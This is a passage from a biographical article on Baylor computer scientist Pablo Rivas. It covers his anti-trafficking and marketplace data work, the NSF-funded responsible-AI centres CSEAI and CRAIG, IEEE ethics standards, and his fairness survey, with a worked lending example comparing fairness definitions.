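Neither label identifies a confirmed crime. Two people who work together by choice may share a phone, and someone who advertises in distant cities may travel for work. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025), from a separate anti-trafficking project, calls it a significant challenge to tell victims' advertisements apart from voluntary ones and scams. A model trained on the Baylor labels could therefore reproduce the team's assumptions accurately and still be poor at finding victims. Rivas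 and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were open to bias. They reported no score for detecting trafficking because their aim was to help others build datasets.

They also withheld the data to protect possible victims, and warned that police or others could misuse such methods against legitimate sex workers. They recommended using the results only alongside other evidence, in investigations that put victims' safety before punishment. Withholding the data makes the work harder to check, since other researchers can repeat the procedure but cannot examine the original labels.

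The car parts work produced papers in 2025. *Leveraging OpenFlamingo for Multimodal Embedding Analysis of C2C Car Parts Data* draws on 650,654 posts from the marketplace OfferUp and 637,679 from Craigslist, along with their pictures. A model converts the text and images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar posts have similar numbers. *Exploring Visual Embedding Spaces Induced by Vision Transformers*, which credits the NSF grant, uses embeddings of pictures alone. Embeddings can help an investigator find posts that resemble each other, such as several listings of the same part. To recognise stolen parts, a program would also need reliable examples of them, for instance from police records.

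### The textbook and quantum machine learning

Rivas's textbook *Deep Learning for Beginners* teaches the type of methods used in most of the studies above. At Baylor he also worked on quantum machine learning, which runs learning methods on quantum computers or simulations of them. dblp lists a 2023 article in the *Journal of Supercomputing* with Bikram Khanal, Javier Orduz and Erich Baker on Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. The algorithm can find one item among a million unsorted ones in under 1,000 steps, while an ordinary search needs about 500,000 on average. A 2024 paper by Khanal and Rivas is about depolarisation, a type of noise that scrambles the information in a quantum computer. Another bibliography, CSAuthors, lists a June 2024 article on using a partly quantum neural network against DDoS attacks.

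## Responsible AI: research centres, IEEE standards and public statements

Rivas came to AI ethics through the Computer Ethics course he taught at Marist. The subject led him into discussions between companies and university researchers, which he described to Baylor Connections in January 2025 as "a very eye-opening world". He also has a Master of Divinity from Truett Seminary, according to Baylor University's *Navigating the Ethical Dilemmas of AI* (2025).

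At Baylor, Rivas worked with colleagues from the humanities through the Baylor Ethics Initiative, a community of scholars from across the university. He and Neil Messer, a professor of theological bioethics, led its AI and Data Ethics Research Group, which discussed privacy, fairness and the common good. Messer was then researching technologies that act on the brain and could manipulate behaviour, according to Baylor University's *Equipping Ethical Leaders* (2025). In January 2025, Rivas said that 12 faculty members from outside engineering and computer science had just begun discussing the next steps in AI ethics research.

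### How an IUCRC works

Rivas helped organise two centres under the NSF's Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers (IUCRC) programme. In these centres, companies pay for university research and help choose it. The NSF covers administration, and the universities provide researchers and facilities.

Ohio State University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)* describes the centre's membership terms. A large company pays $50,000 and gets two votes on the Industry Advisory Board, while a smaller one pays $25,000 and gets one. Members describe problems they face, researchers at the centre's four universities propose projects, and the members vote on which to fund. Members see the results early and can use any resulting inventions without paying royalties.

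Ohio State estimates that each dollar of membership fees brings $17 in research value, much of it because members share the research they fund. CRAIG has eleven members, including Meta, Cisco, Ford and Merck. If all of them paid the full fee, they would raise $550,000, and each would have access to research worth eleven times its own payment. The rest of the estimated value would have to come from NSF and university contributions. The estimate therefore counts all the research a member can access, though a company may have no use for most of it.

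Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern University's Responsible AI Practice, argues in the university's *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern's groundbreaking responsible AI center* that this arrangement protects the research from doubts about industry influence, because academics carry it out to their usual standards. But it protects the findings better than the choice of research questions, because members vote on what to fund and could reject a sound project that might embarrass them, such as a public audit of their own products.

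Three of the four projects for 2026–27 are about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One will audit what data the agents use, and another will attack them automatically to find security flaws. The third will enforce the order of priority among an agent's instructions and record its decisions. The fourth project will study whether management methods for cutting waste can help companies expand their responsible AI work. Ohio State researchers lead all four, although Ohio State University's *CRAIG Overview and Mission* invites proposals from faculty at every partner university.

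### From CSEAI to CRAIG

Rivas's first centre, the Center for Standards and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (CSEAI), began as a planning project with Rutgers University and the University of Miami. According to Rutgers, its part had a $20,000 NSF grant that ran from March 2022 to July 2023. An IUCRC planning grant pays for preparation, such as recruiting companies, and the main research money comes later.

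The planners wanted to help companies and government agencies adopt the many new standards for AI ethics. They promised tools for assessing a system's ethics, a summer school, and a document collection that Baylor would host, partly public and partly for members only. Rutgers would study privacy, ways to explain a model's decisions, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering the data in one place.

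CRAIG has different partners and a wider scope. Ohio State, Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers run it, and its researchers come from law, business and the social sciences as well as computer science. Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State, leads the centre, as the university announced on 27 August 2025 in *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI* (2025). Rivas had heard at the end of July that the NSF would fund the centre. CRAIG plans to support 30 doctoral researchers over five years.

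Neither Baylor nor Ohio State explains how CSEAI led to CRAIG, but CRAIG was most likely a regrouping of CSEAI with new partners. Baylor and Rutgers belonged to both centres, and Rivas led Baylor's part in both. In January 2025 he told Baylor Connections that he was working on "the next round of funding", which suggests a continuing project. Baylor also used the two names at the same time. On 4 March 2025 it called him director of CSEAI, with Rutgers and Miami as partners, and the next day it called him site director of CRAIG. In June 2026, Baylor's *Responsible AI* still named CSEAI as the university's IUCRC.

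Baylor's share of the CRAIG funding is NSF award 2515265. FindGrants, a commercial website that reproduces the NSF's summary of the award, lists a value of up to $209,000 and a date of 30 September 2030, presumably the end date. The summary mentions Baylor's expertise in preventing AI errors and making models easier to interpret. It does not name a principal investigator, so it does not show whether Rivas held the award. Bureauify's *IUCRC Phase I*, a similar copy of the NSF summary for Rutgers's award, lists $510,816.

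Baylor named Rivas as its site director for CRAIG on 7 January 2025 and again in April. In June 2026, Baylor University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance* named Jean Gao of the computer science department as site director and listed four other Baylor faculty members, but not Rivas.

While he was site director, Rivas described CRAIG as a practical service for companies. Baylor would test a client's product for vulnerabilities and fix any it found, and the other universities would help the client follow new regulations. He hoped that companies could eventually stamp their products as responsibly made. Customers would have less reason to trust a stamp from a centre that the company helped to fund, unless someone independent checked the tests.

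### Work on IEEE standards

By September 2021, Rivas was working on AI ethics with the standards arm of the IEEE, and Baylor University described his aim as fair treatment for consumers. According to a later Marist biography, he is a member of the IEEE Standards Association and is involved in the groups developing the "P70XX series", where the P marks a standard still in development. A 2018 list from the Atlanta Fed includes P7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems, P7002 on data privacy and P7003 on algorithmic bias.

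Neither university names a group he joined, his role in it or a document he helped to write. The bias standard, IEEE 7003, is the closest to his research. IEEE (2025) published it that January and names Gerlinde Weger as chair of the working group, which leaves open whether Rivas was a member. None of the published standards can safely be credited to him.

The first standard in the series, IEEE 7000-2021, gives engineers a process for building values into a system. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) explains that engineers identify the people the system affects and what those people care about, turn these concerns into technical requirements, and repeatedly check that the system meets them. One concern about a bank's lending model, for example, might be that it rejects good applicants from a minority more often than other good applicants. The engineers could set a limit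 on the difference in rejection rates and test every new version against it.

The standard is voluntary, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. A bank that ignores the standard faces no penalty under it. Voluntary standards are most useful to organisations that already want to do better, the group CSEAI also hoped to help.

Rivas and Gissella Bejarano, then also at Baylor, edited a special issue of the journal *AI* that accepted papers until August 2023. Their call for papers, *Standards and Ethics in AI*, described "a swarm" of standards and regulations emerging worldwide. They asked for case studies, reports on how standards develop, and ways to quantify fairness.

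### The 2024 survey of fairness

Rivas's most extensive publication on the subject is a survey of research on fair machine learning, written with Tonni Das Jui, also at Baylor. *Fairness issues, current approaches, and challenges in machine learning models* (2024) reviews 94 papers and sorts fairness problems into six groups. It matches solutions to problems so that a newcomer with a particular problem can find the methods for it and their limits. Earlier surveys had usually grouped solutions by when a developer applies them.

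| Problem | Example from the survey |
|---|---|
| Biased training data | In the image collection ImageNet, 45% of the pictures come from the United States and about 1% from China |
| Inherent bias | A hiring model learns from a company's past decisions, which were themselves discriminatory |
| Bias towards protected groups | A loan model relies heavily on race |
| Bias in the model | A model that predicts reoffending uses postcodes, which bring in race and income indirectly |
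| Lack of transparency | A model gives a decision without a reason |
| Conflicting definitions of fairness | Equal results for two groups may require different thresholds for each |

The postcode example shows why deleting race from the data is not enough. One solution in the survey trains two neural networks against each other. The first predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and the second predicts the borrower's race from the first network's output. The first is trained to make accurate predictions that reveal as little as possible about race. Other methods rebalance the data before training or adjust the model's decisions afterwards.

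The survey also covers a less familiar problem, leave-one-out unfairness. Removing one person's record and retraining the model can change the prediction for someone with no connection to them. An applicant could be denied a loan because of whose records happened to be in the data, even if the model is accurate on average.

Jui and Rivas presented their search method as a strength because other researchers could repeat it as new papers appeared. They reported searching 420 papers and selecting 94. The rows of their table show that only 39 of the 94 came directly from the search. They found the other 55 through the reference lists of papers they had already read, and 38 of those were outside the four databases they had searched. (The table's totals for these columns do not match its rows.) Following references is a good way to find influential work, but someone who repeated only the search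 would miss more than half of the survey's material.

Nearly half the papers came from the United States. Because they date from 2009 to 2022, the survey mainly covers models that sort or score people, and it is of little use for the chatbots and agents that now concern CRAIG.

### Fairness, accountability and transparency

In the January 2025 interview, Rivas named fairness, accountability and transparency ("FAT") as three main ethical problems in AI. He said that the right test of fairness depends on the application, and that not every system needs to be fair with respect to gender.

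Lending is a good test of this view. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 63% |

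The model is fair by one common definition, equalised odds, because its error rates are the same for both groups. It is unfair by another, demographic parity, because it approves 56% of group A and only 38% of group B. It also fails a third, predictive parity, because approved applicants from group A are more likely to repay than those from group B. The bank could approve more people from group B to even out the approval rates, but the error rates would then differ.

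Rivas is right that the use matters. If the repayment figures are reliable, equal error rates give a creditworthy person the same chance of approval in either group. If group B repays less often because lenders have long charged it higher interest, the bank has a stronger reason to also look at the approval totals. But his principle does not settle which definition of fairness the bank should use, or who should decide. In the survey, Jui and Rivas had similarly advised developers to weigh several definitions and the trade-offs between them.

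Rivas asked who is responsible when a system causes harm: the developer, the organisation, the user or all of them together. He called a clear answer essential but did not propose one. In the example, the model rejects six people from group B who would have repaid. The developer may have trained it on too few people from that group, the bank may have skipped a test that would have revealed the problem, and a loan officer may have accepted the result without checking the file. One reasonable answer is to hold the bank responsible to the applicant, since it chose to use the model and made the final decision, and let it recover its costs from the developer if the model was faulty. If responsibility were shared without such a rule, the applicant could have nobody to complain to.

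Rivas believes transparency means that people should know why an AI system made a decision, though the average person does not need to know how the system works. The survey gives the example of a credit refusal, where a useful explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the result, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. If the only change that would have helped is a different race, the explanation has exposed discrimination.

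Such explanations have a limit that Rivas did not mention in the interview. A bank could give each rejected person in group B a true and sensible reason, such as low income, without any of them learning that it approves far fewer people from their group. Only somebody who can compare many decisions will see that pattern, so individual explanations need to be combined with the kind of audit that CRAIG lists among its research areas.

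### Other public statements

Rivas has usually presented AI as useful but in need of safeguards. In September 2021 he told Baylor that advances in AI were "incredible" but could also be "a little disarming". He also said that there was "a toxic culture among students and researchers in AI", and that he tried to counter it by helping students with their long-term plans as well as their current projects. In March 2025 he described AI as a tool to help people flourish, and his own work as partly preventive, because the technology could fall into the wrong hands. His project on online marketplaces is one example of this preventive work. He also linked his work to Baylor's Christian mission and said that technology should enhance human dignity.

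By the summer of 2025 he was more worried about education. In Baylor Line's *How AI Has Influenced Higher Education*, he said that the kind of students who would soon arrive at university kept him up at night. He wondered which parts of their brains might not have developed enough if they had relied on ChatGPT. He was responding to a June 2025 study that found a "cognitive debt" in students who used language models. The study looked at current students, so it cannot show how years of use would affect children as they grow up.

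Rivas thought AI suited repetitive university tasks such as grading. He had once imagined a personal chatbot for every student that teachers could monitor to see how the class was doing. On privacy, he noted that Baylor discouraged the use of AI systems it did not host.

Two of his remarks from 2025 about AI's weaknesses have dated quickly. He liked to show classes that a chatbot would confidently count two Rs in "strawberry", a mistake that leading models no longer make. In January he also said that people were "far away" from having robots do all their thinking. That is still literally true, but AI now does much harder intellectual work than it did then.

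Rivas did not discuss alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI in his 2025 interviews with Baylor Connections and Baylor Line. No statement by him on either subject has been found elsewhere. The closest he came was telling Baylor Connections that he studies how AI can fail unexpectedly, how "bad actors" can exploit it and which safeguards might help. This description gives little indication of his views on catastrophic risk.
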